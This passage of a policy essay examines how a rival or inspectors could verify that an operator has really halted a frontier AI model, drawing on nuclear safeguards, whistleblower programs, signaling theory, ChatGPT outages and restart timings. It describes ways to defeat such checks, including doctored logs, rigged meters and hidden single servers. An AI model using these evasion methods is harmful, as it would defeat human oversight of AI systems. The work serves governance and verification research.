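International inspectors get their access from a treaty, so a company can't end it by canceling a contract. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has the most experience of this kind of work. Much of it is bookkeeping. For each site, inspectors calculate

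missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − what they find on the day

This works better for chips than for plutonium, because chips can be counted one by one and can carry serial numbers. Suppose one of M's sites starts the month with 50,000 chips, receives 1,200 and sends 300 away for repair. Inspectors should then find 50,900. If they find 50,892, eight are missing, which is enough to run a copy of K3.1 Pro.

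The IAEA also decides in advance the smallest diversion it must be able to detect. For plutonium the threshold is eight kilograms, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. Nobody has agreed on a similar figure for AI. If the aim is to stop M from serving millions of people, missing a thousand chips might be tolerable, but if even one copy in a government office is dangerous, the threshold has to be eight chips.

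Seals suit a halt that requires the operator to switch its chips off. Inspectors would disconnect each server, fasten a seal through the power socket or the rack door, and record the seal's unique number. On later visits they would look for broken or replaced seals. To decide how many to check, they could use a standard approximation from nuclear inspections:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of seals, d is the number that the operator has secretly broken, and β is the chance inspectors are willing to accept of missing every broken seal. One of M's sites has 6,250 servers. If β is 5% and the operator has restarted 312 servers, checking 60 seals is enough. If it has restarted 31, inspectors would need to check 576 seals, and if it has restarted only one, 5,938, nearly all of them. Electronic seals that report when someone opens them would avoid most of this work, but they cost more and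 give an operator something else to tamper with.

To cover the time between visits, inspectors can point cameras at the doors and sealed racks. The cameras can be kept in tamper-evident housings, with each image digitally signed so that nobody can substitute an old one. The footage can show that nobody has removed a server or reconnected a cable. Seals and cameras are therefore strong evidence that chips are off, but weak evidence that M has stopped on chips still in use, because footage can't show which model a server is running.

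One of the IAEA's best tools would not work for AI. Its inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth and send the samples to laboratories that can detect tiny particles of uranium, sometimes years after the work that produced them. Running M leaves no such residue in a building. The nearest equivalent is logs, but Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the ways to defeat an inspection, and they leave the question of how to detect forbidden inference to later research.

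Other treaties offer models for how often inspectors could visit and how widely they could search. New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year. With the same number, a verifier that divided them equally among M's three sites would visit each one every two months. That is often enough to count chips and check seals, but not to catch M running for a few hours. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which has never entered into force, would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometers around a suspected explosion. An area that size could include a whole city, which would have far too many basements to search for one server.

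Inspectors can also do their job well and still miss a violation. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha while Iraq pursued a secret weapons program, partly in other buildings on the same site. States responded by giving inspectors wider rights, including access to some undeclared places at 24 hours' notice. But someone hiding a file and eight chips could remove them in much less than 24 hours.

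A host state can also withdraw its cooperation. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002, and Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022. The agency could no longer see what was happening, but the expulsion was a public warning. An operator that simply let an auditor's contract expire might give no such warning, so the agreement should treat ending access as ending the halt.

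### Putting inspectors in the whole company

An AI Frontiers article proposes "whole-lab inspection," in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They would have physical access to offices and data centers, and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip activity. They could also question employees and use AI agents to search the files for possible violations. The article argues that this needs little new technology because most AI companies already log their experiments and computing jobs and record employees' screens and keystrokes.

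The proposal is meant to enforce limits on AI development, such as bans on letting AI do research autonomously, but one of its methods applies directly to a halt. Inspectors would monitor how much computing a company uses for internal inference. With access to the chip schedules and the code that loads models, they would have a good chance of noticing a version of M that 1,000 researchers used every day.

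AI Frontiers is much less convincing on small violations, because it relies on sales records, satellite images and electricity data to reveal projects outside the inspected companies. It also says that inspectors can check work logs, since American and Soviet inspectors could count each other's warheads. But an AI system, unlike a warhead, can be copied over a network to a site that the inspectors don't visit.

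Inspections could also expose company secrets. According to the article, inspectors would reveal little that spies can't already steal, since employees change jobs, share ideas freely and may take bribes, and hackers have many ways in. That may be true, but stealing a secret takes time and can fail, so a company would be right to worry about handing it over on the first day. Inspectors checking only whether M is running don't need to read research plans, so an agreement for a halt could give them less access than the proposal does.

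### Who would both sides believe?

Third parties are useful only if the verifier believes them, and many depend on the operator or its government. Google and Huawei each design chips, run a cloud and develop leading models. If Huawei reported that no Chinese model was running on its cloud, the US government would have little reason to treat that as independent evidence, and China would have the same problem with a statement from Google.

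Even an unrelated vendor has a financial reason not to report a violation. Leaving the 45,000 chips that served M's public users idle would cost a cloud provider $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a year at the rental prices SemiAnalysis lists. A provider that suspected a customer of secretly using some of them would lose money by reporting it. An agreement could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring payment for idle capacity or fines for providers that ignore obvious signs of use.

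Government inspectors from the operator's own country have a similar problem. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce even national law consistently, let alone a treaty. But it points to civil nuclear power, where IAEA inspectors work in China alongside two Chinese bodies that belong to Party-led ministries. The local bodies don't have to be independent, because foreign inspectors check the results.

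Brazil and Argentina went further in 1991, when they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Brazilians inspect Argentine sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones, so the inspectors come from the country with the most reason to find a violation. The IAEA also inspects both countries, sometimes using the same instruments but reaching its own conclusions. A mixed team for AI could work the same way, with American inspectors at Chinese sites, Chinese inspectors at American ones, and people from other countries to help settle disputes. It would need enough engineers whom both governments trust, and those who understand these systems best often work for the companies under inspection.

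Both sides also have to trust the instruments, because the operator could rig a meter to hide M and the verifier could plant a listening device in it. Arms-control researchers have dealt with similar worries by having both sides review the design, make more instruments than they need, and choose at random which to install and which to take apart.

Suppose M's site needs 313 meters, one for every 20 servers. The operator supplies 626, and the verifier picks half at random to dismantle. If the operator has rigged ten, the chance that the verifier picks none of them is about 0.1%. If it has rigged only one, the chance is 50%, and that meter could hide 20 copies of M. But the operator would also face a 50% chance of exposure, which might deter it. A second meter on each cable, supplied by the verifier, would make cheating harder.

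Records can be more sensitive than meter readings, so Harack and colleagues propose checking them in a mutually verified data center. Both sides would inspect the building, the machines and the software. The operator could then send in its confidential records, and the software would give the verifier only the result of an agreed check, such as whether the logs record M loading anywhere. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-center computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

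In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers from the US and China, discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. They say existing methods vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will take more research, testing and talks with the authorities.

### When one firm checks another

A firm that wants to check a rival faces a legal problem that states don't. American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a pact in which two companies each withdraw their best model could look like such an agreement. Good motives may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused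 to accept the danger of competition itself as a defense.

The risk is much lower if a government orders both firms to stop, because each is then obeying the law rather than a deal with its competitor. The government could then also send its own inspectors. Without an order, the firms would want clear advice from the authorities before agreeing to anything.

Sharing the evidence is a separate problem, because a full record of a rival's chip use would reveal how many customers it has, what it spends and which projects it favors. Exchanging such information can make it easier for competitors to coordinate prices. Companies planning a merger handle the same problem with a "clean team", a small group of lawyers and consultants who study both sides' confidential data and pass on only approved conclusions. A clean team for a halt would read the logs and tell the other company only whether M had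 run.

The rival would then be relying on a short statement from auditors whose work it can't check. It could ask for a say in choosing them, and both firms could pay into a common fund so that neither was the auditors' only client. It could also insist that the same team audit both firms, since auditors who let one firm cheat would be deceiving their other client.

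## What can spies, insiders and whistleblowers add?

Auditors and inspectors see only what an agreement entitles them to see, but an engineer who keeps M running after the halt knows about the violation, and so does whoever gave the order. Eight chips in a basement may be too few for any satellite or power meter to detect, but people still have to install them and read M's answers.

People and their messages can also reveal plans. Suppose M really is off, but its operator plans to restart it as soon as the rival deletes its own model. Every meter and seal would correctly indicate a halt. The verifier could learn of the plan only from someone who knew about it, an intercepted message or a stolen document.

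Breaking into the operator's computers could provide unusually direct evidence. Data centers use scheduling software that records which job each chip runs, so an intruder might remotely find M in the records. This wouldn't work on a hidden server with no outside connection. It is also risky because an operator that discovers the intruder can't tell whether they came to read a log or to steal M's weights.

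Scher suggests searching financial records for signs of chip rentals and hiring. But Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programs, because it needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace. Secret use of a finished model would be even harder to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the owners of about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far might remain unknown even after a thorough search. It recommends rewarding people who report hidden sites.

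### Whistleblowers, interviews and espionage

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. All six are meant for large projects.

A whistleblower program gives staff a safe way to report a violation and a reason to do so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

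An operator could watch its employees' computers and block their messages, so Baker and colleagues propose that it regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building secured by the verifier. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit wouldn't give a whistleblower away. While there, staff could check the operator's declarations on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives could see. For example, an engineer who had used M on Tuesday might find that the log listed M's chips as idle that day.

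Both sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose, and nobody would be allowed to hand over code or weights. To discourage false accusations, the verifier would pay rewards only for reports it had independently confirmed. The operator might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. Baker and colleagues propose checking names against publications and social media, and testing whether the people sent have the knowledge their jobs require.

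Employees may also reveal a violation by accident in interviews. If two engineers on the same team, interviewed separately, give conflicting accounts of the same week's work, inspectors have a reason to look further. The treaty banning chemical weapons already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit.

Better lie detection would make interviews more useful, and Scher suggests paying for research on it. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it. Existing polygraphs are a poor substitute. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

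Intelligence agencies can work without the operator's permission. Baker and colleagues say the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, but they think giving an international body its own spies would create new risks for every state. Without such spies, countries with weak intelligence services would have to rely on what stronger ones chose to tell them.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because an operator could use a few loyal people and tell each only what they need to know. They counted 287 people who helped develop GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, but running a finished model takes far fewer people. For when AI takes over more of the work, they suggest training the AI systems themselves to report violations, although someone could remove that training.

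### How likely is anyone to report it?

Suppose N people know that M is still running, and each has the same chance p of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report follows the same formula as random checks of network records:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Estimating p is the hard part. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated it from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The results were about four in a million for the first two and 245 in a million for the third. The last row of the table assumes 1%, a much higher figure that a well-run reward program might achieve.

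| Chance that each person reports in a year | 20 people | 200 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (lowest estimate) | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 0.0245% (highest estimate) | 0.5% | 4.8% | 39% |
| 1% (assumed) | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. Yet at his lowest estimate of the leak rate, a group of 1,000 would have only a 0.4% chance of exposure each year. That estimate is deliberately low, since it assumes that all 30,000 NSA staff knew about PRISM. But the sample includes only secrets that came out, which biases the estimate upward.

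A verifier can also use the table to judge how much to infer from a lack of reports. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the operator is cheating, and p is 1%. A year without reports should lower that estimate to about 3% if a violation would involve 200 people, but only to 17% if it would involve 20.

Loyalty and fear make silence even less informative. If 180 of the 200 people would never report, the chance of a report falls from 87% to 18%. The chance also falls to 18% if everyone is willing to report but fear of punishment cuts each person's probability of reporting to 0.1%.

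The formula also fails when people's decisions depend on the same thing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator has picked only people who would never talk, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of a report can't exceed 50%, even with 2,000 people. People may also stay silent because they assume that a colleague will speak up.

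Reports can also come too late. Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines a random sample of well-known whistleblowers from several industries. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it lasted a median of three years. A rival that has switched off its own best model would want to learn of cheating much sooner.

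Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously, but the share is probably higher among whistleblowers in general, because anonymous ones seldom become famous. The sample also leaves out everyone who stayed silent, so it can't be used to estimate p.

### The Soviet Union and Iraq

The Soviet biological weapons program is a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then expanded its program under cover of a civilian drug organization, Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak but couldn't prove it.

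Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, was the first senior insider to describe the program in detail. He defected to Britain in 1989, when Biopreparat had been operating for about 16 years. If 30,000 people knew its purpose, Grimes's method gives a p of about 1.5 in a million, roughly a third of the lowest estimate in the table. Many of them probably knew only about their own work or believed it was defensive, so p may have been higher among those who understood the program. But an operator hiding M could also keep most of its staff ignorant.

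In Iraq, intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake. In October 2002, US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. One important source was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German intelligence passed on his claims but refused to let the Americans question him directly. US military intelligence circulated nearly 100 reports from him. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed them in 1991. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

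Intercepted messages misled analysts too. In 2002, American agencies overheard two Iraqi commanders discussing removing the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. The agencies took this as an attempt to hide weapons. A later US military study of captured Iraqi records concluded that the regime had been trying to ensure it complied with UN resolutions.

This case is especially relevant to a halt because Iraq had stopped making the weapons and its rivals didn't believe it. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but he could not prove that none remained, and Iraq had lied to inspectors for years. An operator with a similar record might find it just as hard to convince anyone that M was off, whatever its staff said.

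### What protection whistleblowers have

Existing laws protect some people who report dangers from AI, but they seldom protect reports to a foreign verifier.

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and protection for private-sector workers generally covers only specific kinds of wrongdoing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

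The proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, two senators proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Someone who reported that M was still running might have to argue that M was dangerous to be protected, unless the halt was part of US law.

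California's SB 53 protects staff who report either a violation of that law or a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law now covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who noticed M running on an unlisted server might not qualify, and a contractor would not.

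Legal protection for insiders is even less clear if a government runs M itself. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds it uncertain how far existing US law would protect insiders in a government-led AI project, and adds that they might struggle to prove a "substantial and specific danger" when experts disagree about the risks.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 it has also covered the AI Act. An employer that punishes a whistleblower has to prove it had another reason. But the directive would protect someone who reported a violation of an AI halt only if EU law required the halt, and it excludes classified information.

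China has no general whistleblower law. Various rules encourage people to report certain violations to Chinese authorities, sometimes for a reward, and a 2019 government policy called for systems to protect and reward insiders. But giving foreigners state secrets or intelligence can lead to life in prison or, in the most serious cases, a death sentence.

American law is also harsh on people who give secrets to foreigners. It lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to American officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not to foreign inspectors. Stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. A halt agreement would therefore need each country to legalize narrow reports to the verifier, and staff would have to believe that their country would keep its word. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of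 Israel's nuclear program to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

### Why intelligence is hard to use in a dispute

Suppose a spy reports that the operator's leaders ordered M's restart at a meeting of five people. If the verifier quotes the order in public, the operator has only five suspects. The operator could also have given each person a slightly different version, so that a quotation would identify the source. If the verifier keeps the details secret, other countries have to take its word, and many would be reluctant to do so after the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons.

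A similar problem arose in the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. Western governments gave the IAEA documents that appeared to describe work on a warhead, and Iran called them forgeries. The agency complained that some of those governments restricted what it could show Iran, which made it harder to discuss the documents in detail.

A state may keep denying a secret program even when its rivals have excellent intelligence about it. After Pasechnik's defection, Britain and the United States confronted Soviet leaders privately. Western experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied making weapons. Russia admitted to the program only in 1992, more than two years after Pasechnik described it.

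Secret intelligence is therefore often most useful for deciding where to inspect. If inspectors find M running at the address a spy gave, the verifier can present that evidence without mentioning the spy. But the operator could move a single server before the inspectors arrived, and a sudden visit to the right basement would itself suggest that someone had informed the verifier.

### What a firm may learn about a rival

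A firm can't legally do most of what an intelligence agency does. American trade-secret law forbids obtaining secrets by theft, bribery, deception, hacking or persuading someone to break a duty of confidentiality. A firm may read a rival's job advertisements, patents and public filings, attend its talks, and buy and study its products. It can also hire the rival's former employees, but it can't ask them to reveal secrets.

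Watching from outside can also be illegal. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours v. Christopher* (1970), someone had hired two photographers to photograph a half-built chemical plant from a plane. A federal appeals court ruled that this was an improper way to discover a trade secret under Texas law, even if the plane had flown legally. A thermal image of a finished data center would reveal much less about how the rival works, but a firm would be wise to get legal advice before sending up a drone.

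Paying a rival's engineer to say whether M is running would probably be inducing a breach of confidentiality. Two firms that want such reports could instead agree to let their staff break confidentiality only to tell a shared auditor that a supposedly halted model is running. The auditor could take anonymous reports and pay rewards from a fund both firms had paid into in advance. An engineer could then report a violation without giving the competitor any other secrets.

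## Does visible economic damage show that a halt is real?

Staff reports, power meters and inspections are all ways to detect M directly. A rival could instead look at what the operator has lost. If customers are complaining, software teams have slowed down and the share price has fallen, the halt has caused someone large losses, which an operator that only wanted to look honest might not have been willing to cause. Economists and political scientists have worked out when this reasoning is sound, and a halt often fails to meet their conditions.

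### When a loss is evidence of honesty

Signaling theory began with *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which considers employers who can't tell in advance which applicants will be productive. Suppose good workers are worth 2 to an employer and poor ones 1, and employers pay 2 to people with a degree and 1 to everyone else. Poor workers find a degree harder, so they would need a raise of at least 1.5 to make the effort worthwhile, while good workers would need only 0.75. The actual raise is 1, so only good workers get the degree, and employers can use it to identify them even if it taught them nothing.

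*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) applies the idea to states and distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A government sinks costs when it pays up front, for example by mobilizing troops. It ties its hands when it makes a public threat or promise that would embarrass it at home if it backed down. The sales an operator loses after withdrawing M are sunk costs, while a public promise to keep M off ties its hands.

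In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. But everyone can see whether a state that threatened war goes on to fight, whereas a cheating operator runs M in secret. The operator loses sales whether or not anyone detects the cheating, but it faces a penalty for breaking its promise only if someone finds out, so tying its hands adds little without other checks.

For the loss to distinguish honest operators from cheats, two conditions have to hold:

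Cₕ < V and C꜀ > G

Cₕ is the disruption's cost to an honest operator, and V is the agreement's value to that operator. C꜀ is the same disruption's cost to a cheat, and G is the cheat's gain from getting its rival to stop while secretly keeping M itself.

Suppose ending M's public service costs any operator $30 billion a year. An honest operator fears what such systems might do, so it values a mutual halt at $50 billion. A cheat doesn't share that fear, and its gain depends on how much use it can make of its hidden copy.

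| Billions of dollars a year | Honest operator | Cheat with M on one server | Cheat using M throughout its research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the agreement | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Cost of the visible disruption | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Net result | +20 | −10 | +5 |

The disruption would deter a cheating operator that could run M on only one server, but not one that could use M throughout its research, which is the kind a rival has most reason to fear. To deter both, the disruption would have to cost between $35 billion and $50 billion. Above $50 billion, the honest operator would refuse the deal too.

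A halt is also a worse signal than a degree. In Spence's model, a degree signals ability because less able workers find studying harder. But a halt is easier for a cheating operator than for an honest one, because the cheat still has M. A halt therefore signals honesty only if honest operators value the agreement much more than cheats do, which a rival cannot observe directly.

The damage from a halt also builds up over time. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds "installment costs" to Fearon's list of mechanisms and finds in experiments that each one can make a signal more credible when the costs are high. But if a halt costs $30 billion a year, two weeks of it cost only about $1.2 billion, which almost any cheat could afford.

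### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best-studied case for judging how much damage outsiders could see is from 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old. On March 31, Italy's data protection authority ordered a stop to the service over privacy concerns, and Italians lost access until late April. Researchers could compare them with people in neighboring countries who still had access.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) covers more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. But only about 2.4% of such programmers released anything on a given day. With roughly 960 of them in the Italian sample, that is a drop from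 about 23 people a day to 12. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

A year later the same economists replaced that study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed over 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain and found no significant effect on overall output. Italians did close fewer "issues", such as reported bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the ban, possibly because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. A separate analysis, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban.

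Of three analyses of one real withdrawal of ChatGPT, one found a large but brief drop, one found no overall change and one found a moderate drop. A rival relying on any one of them could have misjudged whether ChatGPT was off.

Many Italians may have kept using ChatGPT, which would partly explain the weak effect. Virtual private networks (VPNs) make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier study. The number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, was about 9% higher over that week.

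A VPN wouldn't help if M were off everywhere, so a worldwide halt should hurt more than a national ban. A surge in VPN searches could help a verifier, because it would suggest that people had lost something they wanted and thought it was still available abroad.

Financial markets reacted more clearly than programmers did. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. The same team's *The impact of generative AI on information processing* reports that Italian financial analysts used less AI and published fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

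Share prices have two advantages as evidence. They move within minutes, and an operator would find it expensive to push them down for long. But if investors believed a false announcement that M had stopped, prices would fall just as they would after a true one.

### What recent outages looked like

People now rely on AI much more than they did in 2023, so outages since 2025 are a better guide to what a halt would do today. *AIDA*, the outage registry, includes a study of people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain. When OpenAI's or Anthropic's services failed for eight hours, the number of these developers releasing a new program fell to 67% of normal that day, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 92%. It was down by about the same amount two days later, and the loss over four days was about 15%.

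Programs already running carried on as usual during AI outages. When any of 17 AI companies had an outage, one common type of automated trade ran at 99% of its normal rate. A verifier should therefore look for a fall in new work rather than failures in existing software. Blockchain records suit this purpose because anyone can read them and no government compiles them, although they cover only one small industry.

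Outages may also affect stock trading. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading volume fell significantly when ChatGPT was down, especially for companies with recent news, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025).

Customer complaints are easier to count but harder to interpret. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at nearly the same time. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about 34 minutes, Anthropic blamed its infrastructure, and SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing center in Memphis. Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States alone. For a few hours, someone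 who saw only the complaints could have mistaken the failures for a coordinated halt.

Smaller failures are common. The company Ookla counts the days on which a service gets more than ten times its usual number of complaints. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that these days increased from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, so it passed that threshold on 43% of the days in the quarter. A burst of complaints about Claude that quarter would therefore have been almost no evidence of a halt.

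The number of complaints is a poor measure of economic harm. ChatGPT's worst day in Ookla's data, December 2, 2025, produced 67,567 reports. Amazon's cloud outage on October 20, 2025 produced 315,342, according to NoCode.tech, nearly five times as many. A cloud failure also takes down shops, banks and games, so an operator could generate many complaints by switching off ordinary computing while M kept running.

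The length of an outage is more informative. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* calculates from the companies' own uptime figures that ChatGPT was down for about eight hours in 90 days and Claude's website for about 13. A week of downtime is clearly not an ordinary outage. Complaints would probably fade during that week, though, because people stop reporting a fault once they know the service is down.

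### Why an honest halt may look painless

Users who lose M can often switch to another model. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard during the Italian ban. On September 3, 2026, Google's Gemini stayed online. When Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all had problems, the University of Iowa told its staff and students that it had seen no direct impact on campus users.

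If other models could replace 90% of M's value, the $30 billion disruption would shrink to $3 billion. Both an honest operator and every cheat in the table would gladly accept a loss that small, so economic damage couldn't help show whether the halt was real. A lack of visible damage wouldn't show that the operator was cheating, either.

People can also manage without AI for a while. *AIDA* cites research on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When it went down, they kept up their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from it. So damage that fades after a few weeks is not a sign that someone has secretly switched M back on.

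When the operator is a state, the people who suffer from a halt may not be the ones who decide on it. A government could take M away from the public and keep it for the army and intelligence agencies. If its leaders feel only $10 billion of the $30 billion loss, through lower tax revenue and angry voters, then C꜀ is $10 billion and both cheats in the table yield a net gain. A firm's owners bear the lost sales themselves, so lost revenue is stronger evidence of a firm's honesty than public hardship is of a government's.

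The verifier also has to find out how large the loss was. Listed companies usually publish revenue quarterly or half-yearly, and governments often revise economic statistics long after the event. Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier study cites an argument that AI's effects on productivity are hard to see in national statistics.

A government can also withhold figures or change how it calculates them. China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after it reached a record 21.3%. It resumed publication the following January with a new method that left out students and gave a rate of 14.9%. In a halt, an operator that wanted to look honest would instead be tempted to exaggerate the damage. Verifiers would do better to use data the operator doesn't control, such as foreign customers' bills, job advertisements on international sites and public code releases.

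### Broad, public and long halts

Economic evidence is most useful when a country promises to stop all its AI services for many months. Users then have no domestic substitute, and the losses appear in many unconnected records that an operator would struggle to falsify together.

A longer halt is easier to detect in economic data because chance variation averages out over time. Suppose a country's software output varies by about 10% from week to week for unrelated reasons. A halt that cut output by a third would stand out within a week, but a 5% cut would take about 16 weeks to detect with reasonable confidence, since the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of weeks.

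Over 16 weeks, a recession or a holiday season could produce the same drop. The Italian studies addressed this by using neighboring countries for comparison, but a worldwide halt would affect every country. Researchers would instead have to compare industries that rely heavily on AI with industries that don't.

Even large and lasting economic damage would be evidence only that the public had lost access to the rival's AI systems. Customers would suffer the same losses whether the operator had switched the systems off or was still running them in secret.

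Economic evidence is almost no help in verifying a narrow halt. If M had only 20 trusted clients, its withdrawal would not show up in any national figure. If an army stopped using M to plan operations, its planning might slow down, but that would be a military secret. If M had already left the market, no customer would notice when its developer stopped using it internally.

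## How quickly could a halted system be running again?

A halted AI system can be serving millions of people the next day, so a verified halt protects the other side only for as long as a restart would take. That time depends on whether the operator closed the program and left the servers on, cut the power, removed parts or deleted the model's weights.

### Software off

In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model and brought it back within days. On August 7 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT, which angered many users (Goldman, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, 2025). Paying users had GPT-4o back a day later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI GPT-5 model faces backlash, company brings back legacy models for customers* (2025). Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* says it returned over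 the weekend, behind a setting that shows older models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced its return on August 12, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

OpenAI probably didn't have to restart GPT-4o. It had kept selling the model to developers through its API, so the model was already running and the company mainly had to change a menu. An operator that has only withdrawn public access to M could reverse the halt just as easily.

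If the operator has also unloaded M, each server has to read the weights back into its chips' memory. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with an 805-gigabyte file. Current software took 45 to 117 seconds. K3.1 Pro's file is nearly twice as large, so loading it might take up to four minutes. When the researchers rearranged DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights into one continuous block, they could copy the model between servers in the same rack in 0.32 seconds.

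Loading the weights is often the smaller part of restarting a model. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that small models took 57 to 85 seconds to start, with loading taking only 5% to 11% of that time. Much of the rest went to compiling the model into efficient instructions for a particular chip. *InstantInfer* (2026) measured total startup times of around 300 seconds for models with more than 400 billion parameters.

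Large clusters take longer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that a job on more than 1,000 GPUs needed about 49 minutes to start, including 38.8 minutes spent mostly on compiling. Reusing compiled files from an earlier start cut the 38.8 minutes to 0.4. An operator that expected to restart M would keep those files. Shared storage can also cause delays. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that a training job on 60 servers took 33 minutes on average to load its saved weights and data.

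Servers can start in parallel, so M could probably be back at all three sites in about an hour.

### Power off

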